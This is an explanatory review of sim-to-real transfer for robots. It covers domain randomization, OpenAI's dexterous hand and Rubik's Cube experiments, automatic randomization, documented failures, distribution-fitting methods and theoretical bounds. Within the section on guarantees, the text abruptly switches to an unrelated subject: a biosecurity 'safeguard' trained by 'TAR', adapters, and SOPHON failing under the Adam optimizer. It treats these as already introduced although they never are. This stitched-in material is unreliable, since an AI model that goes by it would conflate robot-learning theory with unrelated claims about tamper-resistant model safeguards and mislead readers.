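Turning an object in the hand is much harder than pushing one, because the fingers constantly make and break contact and one slip can end the attempt. At OpenAI, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues trained a policy to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand (*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, 2018). A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on one rotation, or completed 50 rotations in a row.

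They varied masses by up to 50%, friction by up to 30% and the size of the block by up to 5%, centring many of the ranges on measurements of the real hand. They also added rough approximations of effects the simulator left out, including slack in the motors, delays, lost tracking markers and small random forces on the block. They sometimes withheld information from the policy when they could not simulate it well. For instance, the policy never received readings from the touch sensors in the hand's fingertips.

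The policy managed a median of 50 rotations in simulation and 13 on the real hand, where the ten trials ranged from 1 rotation to 50. When training included no randomization, the median on the real hand was zero. The median was 2 when training left out either the varied physics or the stand-ins for effects missing from the simulator, so both were necessary.

Leaving out sensor noise lowered the median from 13 to 8.5 when an accurate motion-capture system tracked the block, and from 11.5 to 3.5 when the policy relied on cameras. How much a form of randomization helps therefore depends on how far real conditions differ from the simulator's defaults.

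All this variation made training much slower. Reaching the same performance on the task took about three years of simulated experience in a fixed simulation and about 100 years in the fully randomized one.

### Widening the ranges automatically

In the 2018 work, people chose the ranges and adjusted them after trying policies on the robot. Akkaya and colleagues replaced this with automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens each range as the policy improves.

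1. Training starts in a single simulation, set to values measured on the real hand, so every range has zero width.
2. In about half of the runs, the program draws every property from its current range, and the policy practises in the resulting simulation.
3. In the other runs, the program sets one property to the top or bottom of its range and draws the rest as usual. It counts how many goals the policy reaches in a row, up to 50.
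4. Once it has 240 counts for one end of a range, it takes their average. If the average is at least 20, that end moves outwards by 0.02. If the average is 10 or less, it moves inwards by the same amount.
5. The program clears those counts and continues, so the ranges can grow for as long as the policy keeps up.

The 0.02 is in rescaled units, and for the cube's size, one step changes the limit by about 0.3%. The final range ran from 4.9 to 6.6 cm, with an average of 5.7 cm, so the upper limit must have moved outwards about fifty times. That takes about 12,000 test runs for that limit alone. In the block task, ADR ended up varying the block's size by about 16% in either direction, compared with 5% in 2018.

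To measure the overall breadth of the ranges, Akkaya and colleagues average the logarithms of their widths:

$$B = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \ln\left(\phi_i^{H} - \phi_i^{L}\right)$$

Here d is the number of ranges, and $\phi_i^{L}$ and $\phi_i^{H}$ are the lower and upper ends of range i. If every range doubles in width, B rises by ln 2, or about 0.69.

They tested the method on the block task, running ten trials per policy on the real hand. The simulated tests all used the hand-chosen ranges.

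| Training | Breadth B | Mean rotations in simulation | Mean on the real hand | Median on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, 13.8 days | At most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR after 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR after 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR after 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR, longer and larger run | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
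| ADR, broadest run | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The policies that trained for 13.8 days give the fairest comparison, because they differed only in their training simulations. They did about equally well in simulation, but the ADR policy achieved about five times as many rotations on the real hand. This counts against Jakobi's claim, since a policy can work reliably across a range of simulations and still fail on the robot. The other rows are weaker evidence that broader ranges help, because the policies with broader ranges also trained for longer, and the last two used more computing power.

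ADR can widen the ranges of only those properties the simulator models. To stand in for the rest, Akkaya and colleagues added neural networks, with new random weights for each attempt, that disturbed the policy's actions and pushed on the object.

### Solving a Rubik's Cube

Akkaya and colleagues then moved to the Rubik's Cube, which is much harder to simulate because its pieces press on one another, flex and lock. They did not seriously try to match the physics of a real cube. An existing program worked out the sequence of moves, so the policy only had to carry them out.

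In each trial, the hand started with a solved cube and applied the same full scramble, which is about as hard as solving the cube. The scramble required 43 successful moves (26 quarter-turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube). In most tests, sensors built into the cube measured the angles of its faces, while cameras tracked its position and orientation.

| Training | How the system sensed the faces | Mean moves | Half the scramble (22 moves) | Full scramble (43 moves) |
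|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months of training | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months of training, broadest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

Each row covers ten trials, so the 20% for the full scramble is two successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. The best policy had trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience, and its developers had also improved the simulator and the network. A policy trained only in simulation can sometimes do a very difficult physical task, but this one was far from reliable.

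The researchers also disturbed the hand in ways that training had not included. They put a rubber glove on it, tied several fingers together, covered it and the cube with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. The policy still managed several face turns and flips under all these conditions. Akkaya and colleagues didn't measure success rates, however, so these tests, though often cited as evidence of robustness, don't show how much the disturbances reduced performance.

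### Adapting through memory

Randomization might prepare a policy for the real world in at least two ways. The policy could learn one cautious behaviour that works tolerably in every simulation, or it could learn to infer its conditions and adjust to them. Adjusting requires memory, because a policy cannot determine a block's weight from a single observation.

A policy without memory succeeded in two thirds of the real trials with the puck, which suggests that cautious behaviour can achieve a lot. Memory mattered more for the hand. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that policies with memory managed a median of 13 rotations on the real hand, compared with 3 to 3.5 for policies without it, though they ran these tests at different times on a robot that often needed repairs. Both kinds of policy did equally well in simulation without randomization, so memory helped with turning the block only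 when conditions varied.

A policy's internal state also contains information about its surroundings. After five seconds of simulated handling, Andrychowicz and colleagues could predict from that state whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, although the policy had not been explicitly trained to record the block's size. Akkaya and colleagues repeated this with four policies at different stages of ADR training, and accuracy rose from 68% for the policy trained on the narrowest randomization ranges to 83% for the one trained on the broadest. Accuracy for the mass of the Rubik's Cube was only 50% to 60%, perhaps because mass matters little when the hand turns the cube slowly.

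These measurements show that the information is present but not that the policy uses it. To test that, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips and interfered after the tenth and thirtieth flips. Without interference, the average time per flip fell from about 5.6 seconds to 4 seconds during a trial. When they erased the policy's memory and changed nothing else, the next flips took longer, and then the times fell again. This is the clearest evidence that the policy relies on what it has learned during the trial.

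Changing the physics mid-trial also slowed the policy, and it caused more drops than erasing the policy's memory did, presumably because the policy was still acting on what it had learned about the old conditions.

A third test disabled a randomly chosen joint, which training had not done. Failures jumped and then gradually became rarer, but the policy never did as well as with all its joints working. It also did worse than in trials where the joint had been broken from the start. Memory therefore helped the policy adjust partially to damage it had not trained for, though the evidence comes from simulation.

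The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Only its internal state changes, and the network learns how to update that state through training in varied simulations.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work on walking robots relies heavily on the same mechanism. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, describes a 2021 method that lets a four-legged robot estimate its conditions from its recent movements and adapt within a fraction of a second. In 2024, Radosavovic and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on histories of observations and actions from randomized simulations. Without any real-world training, the transformer controlled a humanoid robot called Digit as it walked outdoors and coped with disturbances.

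In 2025, Ai and colleagues randomized the robot's body as well. They trained walking policies on about a thousand computer-generated bodies and found that the policies generalized better as the number of bodies grew. They then transferred a policy directly to two real robots outside the training set, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid Unitree H1. As He and Xu point out, almost all the evaluation took place in simulation, and the real robots shared a convention for controlling their motors.

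Work on robot hands still uses domain randomization too. *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies joint damping by a factor between 0.3 and 3, the same range OpenAI used in 2018. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) gradually increases random forces and tracking-marker loss during training, but on a fixed schedule rather than in response to the policy's performance. Its training ran 16,384 simulations at once on a single GPU, whereas OpenAI's standard setup in 2018 used eight GPUs and 6,144 CPU cores.

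Some recent successes relied less on random variation. SplatSim, from 2025, trains manipulation policies on images reconstructed from real scenes, which makes the simulation more realistic instead of more varied. He and Xu report that its policies succeeded in 86% of real-world attempts, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

The evidence behind such figures is often weak. He and Xu graded one main claim about transfer from each of 185 papers on robot learning. Only 15 papers both isolated the effect in question and reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication that met their definition.

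### How new were the conditions?

A test on a real robot usually combines more than one degree of novelty. The real values of randomized properties often fell within the training range, so in those respects the real world was close to a fresh draw from that range. For example, the real puck weighed about 0.2 kg, and training had covered 0.1 to 0.4 kg. But OpenAI's 2018 simulator treated all surfaces as rigid and turned the joints directly, while the real hand has deformable surfaces and tendons that pull its joints. No simulation included these effects, so they count as unvaried settings.

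| Test | Degree of novelty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Locating objects in real photographs (Tobin and colleagues) | Extended range: real textures instead of random patterns | Average error of about 1.3 cm |
| Food items as distractors (Tobin and colleagues) | Extended range: new types of distractor | 9 of 10 grasps |
| Pushing a puck with a real arm (Peng and colleagues) | Fresh draw for the randomized properties, unvaried setting for effects missing from the simulator | 89% success |
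| Packet of chips under the puck (Peng and colleagues) | Unvaried setting | 91% success |
| Turning a block in a real hand (Andrychowicz and colleagues) | Fresh draw for the randomized properties, unvaried setting for effects missing from the simulator | Median of 13 rotations out of 50 |
| Full scramble of a real cube (Akkaya and colleagues) | The same mixture, with wider ranges | 2 of 10 trials |
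| Poking the cube (Akkaya and colleagues) | Fresh draw or extended range, since training included random forces | Not measured |
| Rubber glove (Akkaya and colleagues) | Extended range for friction, unvaried setting for the shape and stretch of the glove | Not measured |
| Tied fingers, blanket (Akkaya and colleagues) | Unvaried setting | Not measured |
| Broken joint in simulation (Akkaya and colleagues) | Unvaried setting | Partial recovery |
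| Walking on Go2 and H1 robots (Ai and colleagues) | Fresh draw or extended range, since training varied the body | Transferred without further training |

Some of these labels are debatable. If leaving the simulator counts as a different kind of change, every real trial reaches the highest degree, and otherwise none of the tests does. In every case, the policy or detector performed the task it was trained for, and its inputs and outputs had the same form as in training.

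The packet of chips is the best measured success on a real robot with a setting that the simulation did not vary. It is a mild success, because a policy trained on a wide range of friction had already had to cope with a puck that slid unpredictably.

The developers also knew more about the real world than the simulations contained. They measured their robots before choosing the randomization ranges, and in 2018 OpenAI's team alternated between adjusting the randomization and testing on the real hand. Tests on the hand therefore influenced the training, even though the policy never trained on it. In 2019, after modifying the hand and its surroundings, Akkaya and colleagues tested the 2018 block policy on the robot again, and the median number of rotations fell from 13 to 2.

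## When has randomized simulation failed on real robots?

Experiments have traced failures of randomized simulation to several causes. The simulator may lack an effect that the real robot has. The sampled ranges may be so wide that the policy becomes cautious or never learns the task. The policy may have overfitted to the particular simulations used in training. The developers may also have held important properties fixed while varying irrelevant ones.

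### An effect missing from the simulator

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors, to trot and gallop. Their physics engine idealised the robot in two ways. The simulated motors stayed stable under strong corrections that made real motors oscillate, and the simulated sensors registered the effect of every command instantly, whereas the real ones took 15 to 19 milliseconds.

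The researchers took a Minitaur apart, weighed and measured the pieces, and wrote a new motor model from the equations for an ideal electric motor. The real robot still sank to its feet under controllers that worked in simulation, because a real motor's torque levels off as the current rises. They added this limit to the model, along with the delays they had measured.

They trained three groups of 100 trotting controllers, with random pushes of 130 to 220 newtons in two of the groups. From each group, they picked the three controllers that scored best in simulation and ran each one three times on the robot.

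| Simulator | Pushes in training | Score in simulation | Score on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | Good | Poor |
| Original | Yes | Good | Poor |
| With the new motor model and delays | Yes | Good | Similar to simulation |

The controllers worked on the robot only when the simulator included both the motor model and the delays. Randomization in this improved simulator narrowed the remaining gap between simulation and the robot. In the best group, the robot trotted more than three metres without falling in all nine runs.

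He and Xu cite this work as evidence that randomizing dynamics alone is not enough, but the group that failed had trained with random pushes, while properties such as mass and friction stayed fixed. Tan and colleagues group random pushes with randomized dynamics because the two had similar effects in other tests. Varying the delay directly might have worked better than pushes, but that is only possible in a simulator that includes delay.

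Simple arithmetic shows why pushes can't stand in for a delay. Suppose a controller measures how far the robot leans and, at each step, corrects by 1.5 times the lean it sees. Without a delay, a lean of x becomes x − 1.5x = −0.5x. The lean halves at every step, so the controller recovers from any push. With a delay of one step, the lean follows

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 1.5\,x_{t-1}$$

and a lean of 1 becomes −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75 and then 3.6. Training with pushes but no delay gives the controller no reason to correct more gently.

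Motors and friction cause similar trouble elsewhere. In their review, Muratore and colleagues note that simulators often underestimate friction, so a policy may send commands too weak to move the real robot. One remedy is to replace the simulator's motor equations with a learned network, which Hwangbo and colleagues did in 2019, according to He and Xu. Policies trained in that simulator worked directly on ANYmal, another four-legged robot, and could get it up after a fall.

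### Ranges that are too wide

In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) isolated the effect of randomization width by varying only the sideways position of a cabinet. A simulated arm had to open the cabinet's drawer, and the position changed between attempts. The policy learned to open the drawer when the standard deviation of the position was 2 cm. When the standard deviation was larger, up to 10 cm, the policy reached the handle but never opened the drawer.

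The policy received the handle's position as an input, so one policy could in principle have handled every cabinet. The problem was probably in the learning, since the network was small and training lasted only 200 iterations. In another task, where the arm had to swing a peg on a rope into a hole, wide randomization ranges produced attempts that no policy could complete, such as those with a peg too big for the hole.

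Randomizing over a wide range of conditions can lower performance even when learning succeeds, because a policy that can't tell which conditions it is in has to choose one behaviour for all of them. Tan and colleagues tested their controllers in simulations with different masses, delays and other properties. Controllers trained with randomization had more even scores, but a lower average and a lower peak, than those trained without it.

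Ranges can also be too narrow. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) compares three sets of randomization ranges for a humanoid's walking policy. The error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.27 m/s with wide ranges, and 0.20 m/s with intermediate ranges that the developers had adjusted for this robot. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly differed.

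OpenAI succeeded with its broadest randomization ranges, which seems to conflict with these findings. However, OpenAI widened the ranges only while the policy was performing well enough, and its policies had memory, which Tan and Chebotar's policies lacked. Wider ranges may hurt performance less when a policy can infer the conditions it is operating in.

### A robot that did not need randomization

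Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, questioned whether randomizing dynamics is necessary. They trained policies for Laikago, a four-legged robot, to trot and pace in a simulator with fixed dynamics, and the policies worked on the real robot straight away. The trotting policy maintained balance with an extra 10 kg on the robot's back and with a delay of 16 ms, neither of which was present in training. The manufacturer's figure for body mass is usually accurate to within 5%, and the real delay was under 4 ms, so the policy could tolerate much larger errors than the simulator was likely to contain.

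An earlier team had needed extra adaptation on the hardware to get the same robot model to walk, even with randomization. Xie and colleagues suspected the policy's design was responsible and tried to reproduce the failure. In one version they removed the body's velocity from the policy's inputs, and in another they made the joint control four times as stiff. They trained each version with and without randomized mass, inertia, stiffness and delay. The table gives the largest disturbance in simulation at which the policy stayed upright for more than ten seconds, averaged over three policies.

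| Policy | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing, original design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | Worked |
| Pacing without velocity input | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | Failed |
| The same, with randomization | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | Failed |
| Trotting, original design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | Worked |
| Trotting with stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | Failed |
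| The same, with randomization | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | Failed |

Randomization more than doubled the tolerable delay, but it lowered the average tolerance for extra mass from 18 kg to 8 kg, even though training varied mass. That drop is uncertain because the tolerance differed widely between policies with stiff joints and no randomization. Randomization also could not make up for the missing velocity reading. The pacing robot kept falling sideways even after training with sideways pushes. In the original design, which already worked, randomization reduced the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s.

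One experiment favoured randomization. When Xie and colleagues randomized only the delay, up to 20 ms, the longest delay the policy could handle rose from 17 to 32 ms, both in simulation and on the robot. The policy therefore tolerated delays up to 12 ms beyond the sampled range. Xie and colleagues recommend randomizing only where tests reveal a significant modelling error, but warn that other robots and faster movements may need more randomization than their robot did.

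### Overfitting to the sampled simulations

Training draws a finite number of simulations and favours whichever policy scores best in them. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimization bias. Let J(θ, ξ) be the score of policy θ in a simulation with properties ξ. With n sampled simulations, the bias is

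$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i)\right] - \max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,J(\theta, \xi)\,]$$

The first term is the score that training appears to reach, averaged over the samples it could draw. The second is the best average score any policy can reach over the whole distribution. The first is never lower than the second, because training can fit the policy to chance features of the sample.

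Their own illustration is a catapult that stands on either Mars or Venus and needs one setting for both. An even simpler case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a policy is a single number, the ideal number is 1 in half of all simulations and 3 in the other half, and the loss is the squared distance from the ideal. The best policy is 2, with an average loss of 1. Now train on just two simulations:

| Ideal numbers drawn | Probability | Trained policy | Loss in training | Average loss over all simulations |
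|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25% | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 25% | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| *Average* | | | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Training appears to reach a loss of 0.5, but the lowest loss any policy can achieve over the whole distribution is 1, so the bias is 0.5. The trained policy's real average loss is 1.5, three times the apparent loss. In this example the bias with n simulations is 1/n, so with a thousand simulations it is only 0.001.

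Muratore and colleagues turned the idea into a test for deciding when to stop training:

1. Train a candidate policy on a set of sampled simulations.
2. Draw several fresh sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference in that reference's own simulations, using the same random seeds, and record how much better the reference does. If the candidate wins, try the other references there, and count the difference as zero if none of them beats it.
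4. Resample these differences many times to get an upper bound on the candidate's average shortfall, at a chosen level of confidence.
5. Stop if the bound is below a chosen threshold. Otherwise, start again with more simulations.

In the example, a candidate of 1 would lose by 4 to a reference trained on two simulations whose ideal is 3. Under the test, the developers would then need more simulations. The test takes a lot of training, most of which goes into references that the developers throw away.

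The researchers tried the method on two real devices, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Policies trained in a single simulation solved both tasks in simulation but failed on the real devices in 38 of 40 runs with the ball and all ten with the pole. Policies trained with the stopping test mostly worked, but so did policies from EPOpt, an older randomization method without the test. The results therefore support randomization more clearly than they support the test.

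The test also covers only new draws from the simulated distribution. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes this distribution includes the real system, which nobody can guarantee. All the policies did worse on the real cart than in simulation. The researchers attribute this to effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear, which more draws from the same simulator would not have revealed.

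A policy can also overfit to what all its simulations have in common. Minitaur controllers that received the motor angles as well as the body's tilt and rotation scored higher in simulation than controllers without the angles, but lower on the robot. Tan and colleagues suggest that with more inputs, the robot is more likely to encounter combinations that training never produced. But giving a policy fewer inputs doesn't always help, since Laikago failed when it lost its velocity reading.

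### Varying the wrong features

Randomization made the Laikago robot tolerate delays of about 40 ms, although its real delay was below 4 ms, while its tolerance for pushes fell. Some properties have no effect, such as the mass of an idealised rolling ball, an example from the review by Muratore and colleagues, which makes no difference to how the ball rolls. Unnecessary variation also takes computing time, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of properties.

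Developers often discover which properties matter by trial and error. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that varying how strongly the motors respond to errors had no clear benefit and did not improve real-world success. Starting each attempt with a random body velocity helped, because training then produced a stable forward motion almost immediately. These are informal observations, without a controlled comparison.

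Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, argue that variation need not be realistic but must affect the features that vary in the real world. They trained arms to perform tasks from camera images while randomly changing the background and table. In most of their simulated tasks, this variation alone did not prepare the policy for new backgrounds. The policy also needed an extra loss that trained the network to represent equivalent situations similarly even when the backgrounds differed. On a real arm, the policy trained with this loss touched its target in 8 of 10 trials and the one trained without it did so in 5 of 10, but there were too few trials to establish a difference.

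### Repairing the distribution with real measurements

Developers need to know something about the real robot to vary the right features over the right ranges. They traditionally learn this through system identification, which means measuring the robot, or recording its movements and searching for simulator settings that reproduce them. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises identifying the important dynamics first and then randomizing the remaining uncertainty. Even with very accurate settings, a simulator lacks effects that its equations don't include.

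Chebotar and colleagues automated this process with a method called SimOpt, which adjusts a whole distribution of settings. It trains a policy on the current distribution and runs it three times on the robot. It then runs the same policy in thousands of simulations and shifts the distribution towards settings whose movements match the real ones:

$$\min_{\phi_{i+1}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_{\phi_{i+1}}}\left[\,D(\tau_{\xi}, \tau_{real})\,\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}\left(p_{\phi_{i+1}} \,\|\, p_{\phi_i}\right) \le \varepsilon$$

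Here $p_{\phi_i}$ is the current distribution, $p_{\phi_{i+1}}$ is the new one, and D measures the difference between the simulated movement $\tau_\xi$ and the real one $\tau_{real}$. The constraint limits how much the distribution can change in one update, because the recordings come from a policy trained on the old distribution.

The real arm at first missed the hole with the swinging peg, but after two rounds it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The drawer task needed one round, after which the arm opened the drawer in all 20 trials. In that round, the simulator's average friction for the drawer handle rose from almost zero to 2.13, three standard deviations above its starting value, so the original distribution had almost never sampled friction that high. *Physical AI* (2026) notes more generally that a range can include the true value and still be of little use if training rarely samples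 values near it. The fitted friction is not necessarily the true one, because errors in different simulator settings can offset each other.

*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) introduced Bayesian Domain Randomization (BayRn), which needs only the score from each real run. BayRn first trains policies on several randomly chosen distributions, tests them on the robot and fits a statistical model that predicts the real score from the distribution's settings. It then uses the model to choose the next distribution to try, and repeats the cycle.

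The researchers compared the methods in 700 real runs on two tasks: swinging up and balancing a pendulum, and swinging a ball into a cup. Policies trained without randomization failed on both. The typical policies from fixed randomization, SimOpt and BayRn all succeeded on the pendulum, but fixed randomization gave much less consistent results. The comparison put fixed randomization at some disadvantage, because the researchers drew its distributions at random from broad limits, whereas a careful developer would have chosen them by hand.

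SimOpt sometimes went into a "downward spiral" in which a bad update produced a useless policy, the policy's runs contained little information about the robot, and the next update was worse. BayRn avoids this by using only scores, but a low score could mean either that the policy failed to learn in simulation or that it failed to transfer.

BayRn's final average masses and lengths for the pendulum were all within 5% of the manufacturer's values. The researchers believe these small differences were enough to make the policies trained without randomization fail. The Laikago robot, by contrast, could carry an extra 10 kg. How much a policy needs randomization therefore depends on how sensitive the task is to modelling errors.

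### What success without real data means

When roboticists report transfer without real data, they usually mean only that the policy did not train on real runs. Real measurements and tests may still have shaped the training, as they did with OpenAI's hand. Tan and colleagues set their randomization ranges from measurements plus a small margin, and they gave the policy fewer inputs after some trotting policies had failed on the robot. Xie and colleagues chose the joint stiffness by experiment. Muratore and colleagues describe their stopping test as working "without any real-world data", but their model of the ball-balancing device used voltage thresholds measured on its motors.

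Such measurements are good engineering, but they limit what a successful test shows. SimOpt's final trials used the same arms and tasks that had supplied its real recordings. They showed that a few real runs are enough to fit a distribution to a known robot, but they did not test the policy on a robot or condition the developers had never seen. Testing on new hardware after fixing the ranges and the design would give stronger evidence.

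### Gaps in 2025 and 2026

Better graphics and faster simulators have not made simulated contact accurate. He and Xu point out that reconstructing a real scene makes the images more accurate but does not correct errors in contact physics. Touch is especially hard to simulate because it depends on fine surface details that standard robot models omit. He and Xu expect randomization to work less reliably for transferring touch than vision, but they found no controlled study that tested this.

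The gap between simulation and reality is widest for cloth, rope and other soft objects. In a 2018 experiment that He and Xu describe, policies trained with randomized images and physics succeeded about 90% of the time on the easiest cloth task, 47% on hanging a cloth and 40% on folding it diagonally. Later researchers seem to have gained more by transferring something other than a complete policy, such as a single flinging motion refined on the real robot, but the experiments differ too much to rank the methods.

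Much recent work therefore uses real data openly. ASAP, a 2025 method that He and Xu review, uses real runs to learn how the effects of a humanoid's actions differ from those in simulation, then corrects the simulator and continues training in it. Other developers train on simulated and real examples together. *Physical AI* cites a 2025 study by Maddukuri and colleagues in which adding simulated data improved real-world performance by 38% on average. It also reports that simulated data raised success two- to sevenfold when real data were scarce, but that the gains levelled off unless the real data grew too. The best of these policies could distinguish simulated inputs from real ones, although Tobin and colleagues had hoped in 2017 that a model would not. A modest visual difference between simulated and real inputs helped performance.

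## What can be proved about conditions outside the sampled range?

Robots trained in simulation have coped with some conditions that no simulation included and failed in others. Mathematical proofs can establish how much good performance in sampled conditions implies about performance in other conditions. Good performance implies nothing about conditions that the training distribution excludes unless a further assumption connects them to the sampled ones.

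### New draws from the same distribution

Guarantees are strongest for fresh draws, which are new random runs under settings that training sampled. Suppose a fraction q of the runs in the training distribution P would break the safeguard. The chance that n independent draws miss all of them is

$$(1-q)^n$$

TAR's biosecurity training used 750 outer updates. With q = 0.01 and n = 750, the chance is about 0.0005, so training would almost certainly meet such a run. With q = 0, the chance is 1 however large n is. More draws help to find rare runs, but they never produce a run that the distribution excludes. (Here n counts simulated runs, however many times training measures the loss along each one.)

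Training may not remove a failure even when a simulated run exposes it. The objective is an average, so a run with a probability of 1% that breaks the safeguard completely adds only 0.01 to the expected harm. If blocking that run would raise the weighted loss of ordinary ability by more than 0.01, leaving the failure in place scores better on the objective. Training may also fail to remove it because the outer loop follows approximate gradients and later updates can undo earlier ones. SOPHON's safeguard eventually failed against Adam, the optimizer used in all of its simulated runs.

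The fraction q also changes as the weights change, so the runs drawn during training don't measure it for the finished model. To measure it, developers would have to freeze the weights and test them on fresh draws. If the safeguard survives all of 299 independent test runs, developers can be 95% confident that q is below 1%, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 0.05. TAR's training used more than twice that many runs.

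Muratore and colleagues prove a similar result for robots. Their estimate of how far a policy falls short of the best one shrinks, on average, as the number of sampled simulations grows, provided the simulations are independent draws from one distribution.

### When the probabilities change

After release, people choose modifications from another distribution, Q. Suppose Q gives no event more than C times the probability that P gives it. Write H(m) for the harm after modification m, and assume it is never negative. Then

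$$\mathbb{E}_Q[H] = \sum_m Q(m)\,H(m) \;\le\; \sum_m C\,P(m)\,H(m) = C\,\mathbb{E}_P[H]$$

If the safeguard fails in 1% of runs under P and C is 20, it fails in at most 20% of runs under Q. The failure rate reaches 20% only if users pick the failing runs twenty times as often as training did. If training samples six settings equally often and every user chooses the same one of the six, C is 6 and the failure rate is at most 6%. Once C reaches 100, the bound is 100% and therefore uninformative.

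Now let Q give adapters a positive probability while P gives them zero. No finite C then exists, and a different inequality based only on draws from P would not solve the problem. Imagine two safeguards that behave identically in every full-parameter run, failing in 1% of them, but the first resists every adapter and the second resists none. No number of draws from P could tell them apart, yet their failure rates would be 0% and 100% if all users trained adapters.

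The same reasoning applies to changes that look much smaller. TAR's biosecurity training sampled only two learning rates, so a rate halfway between them also has probability zero under P. The bound therefore covers that rate no better than it covers a new optimizer. Most people would expect the intermediate rate to be safer, but this depends on an assumption about how harm varies between settings.

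The bound also shows why a safeguard with a low average failure rate can still fail every time in the worst case. If an attacker always makes the same choice, Q gives a single run all of its probability, and if P gave that run a probability of 0.001, C is 1,000. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 5% in each of a thousand equally likely runs, the average would have to be no higher than 0.005%. Confirming a figure that low would take a very large number of test runs.

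### Chen and colleagues' theorems on domain randomization

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) give the most developed theory of transfer without real data in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*. They represent the simulator as a set of possible worlds that share states, actions and rewards but differ in how actions change the state. Each world corresponds to one setting of physical parameters such as friction and mass. They assume the real world is one of these worlds, though nobody knows which.

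Training picks a world at random at the start of each attempt, with equal probabilities. Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the highest possible average score. Each attempt has T steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The sim-to-real gap is the highest score any policy can get in the real world minus the trained policy's score there, so it can't exceed T. The table gives Chen and colleagues' upper bounds on this gap, leaving out constant factors.

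| Set of simulated worlds | Further condition | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| K worlds | Any two differ by at least δ in the effect of some action | $D K^3 \log(KT)\,\log^2(SKT/\delta)\,/\,\delta^4$ |
| K worlds | None | $D\sqrt{K^3\,T \log(KT)}$ |
| Infinitely many | Scores vary smoothly near the real world | $D\sqrt{d\,T \log(T N)}\,/\,\nu + L\varepsilon$ |

S is the number of states. D is the upper limit on the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other, so all three bounds require that the policy can recover from its mistakes. In the last row, d and N measure how complicated the set of worlds is, and ν is the probability that training samples a world within distance ε of the real one. L is the upper limit on how fast the policy's score can change with distance in that neighbourhood.

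In the second row, the gap grows roughly with the square root of T. If an attempt becomes a hundred times longer, the total gap grows about tenfold and the gap per step falls to about a tenth. Chen and colleagues also prove that no policy can avoid growth of this order in the worst case.

The proof uses another form of the inequality from the previous section. Suppose some policy loses at most B in each of the K worlds, compared with the best policy for that world. Then the policy with the best average loses at most KB in total across the worlds and, because no loss is negative, at most KB in any one of them. This is the change-of-distribution bound with C = K, since the real world has probability 1/K in training and probability 1 in reality. In the first row, Chen and colleagues construct a suitable comparison policy that starts with informative experiments, rules out worlds that don't fit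 the results, and then acts as it should in the world that remains.

Such a policy needs memory. Suppose there are two worlds and two buttons. The left button gives 1 point in the first world, the right button gives 1 point in the second, and the wrong button gives nothing. A policy without memory must press the buttons in some fixed proportion, so it loses at least half of the available reward in one of the worlds. A policy with memory can press either button once, see whether it gave a point, and press the right one from then on. Its expected loss is half a point, no matter how long the attempt lasts. This agrees with OpenAI's experiments, in which policies with memory turned a block in the real hand far more often than policies without it.

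If the first button press is irreversible, memory can't help. The policy has to guess and will lose everything half of the time, which is why the theorems need D. Chen and colleagues prove that without assuming recovery, the gap can grow in proportion to T.

### How much these theorems promise

The bounds describe how losses grow, but they are too loose to predict an actual robot's performance. With ten worlds, D = 10 and the omitted constant set to one, the second bound exceeds T, the largest possible gap, unless an attempt lasts more than about 1.7 million steps.

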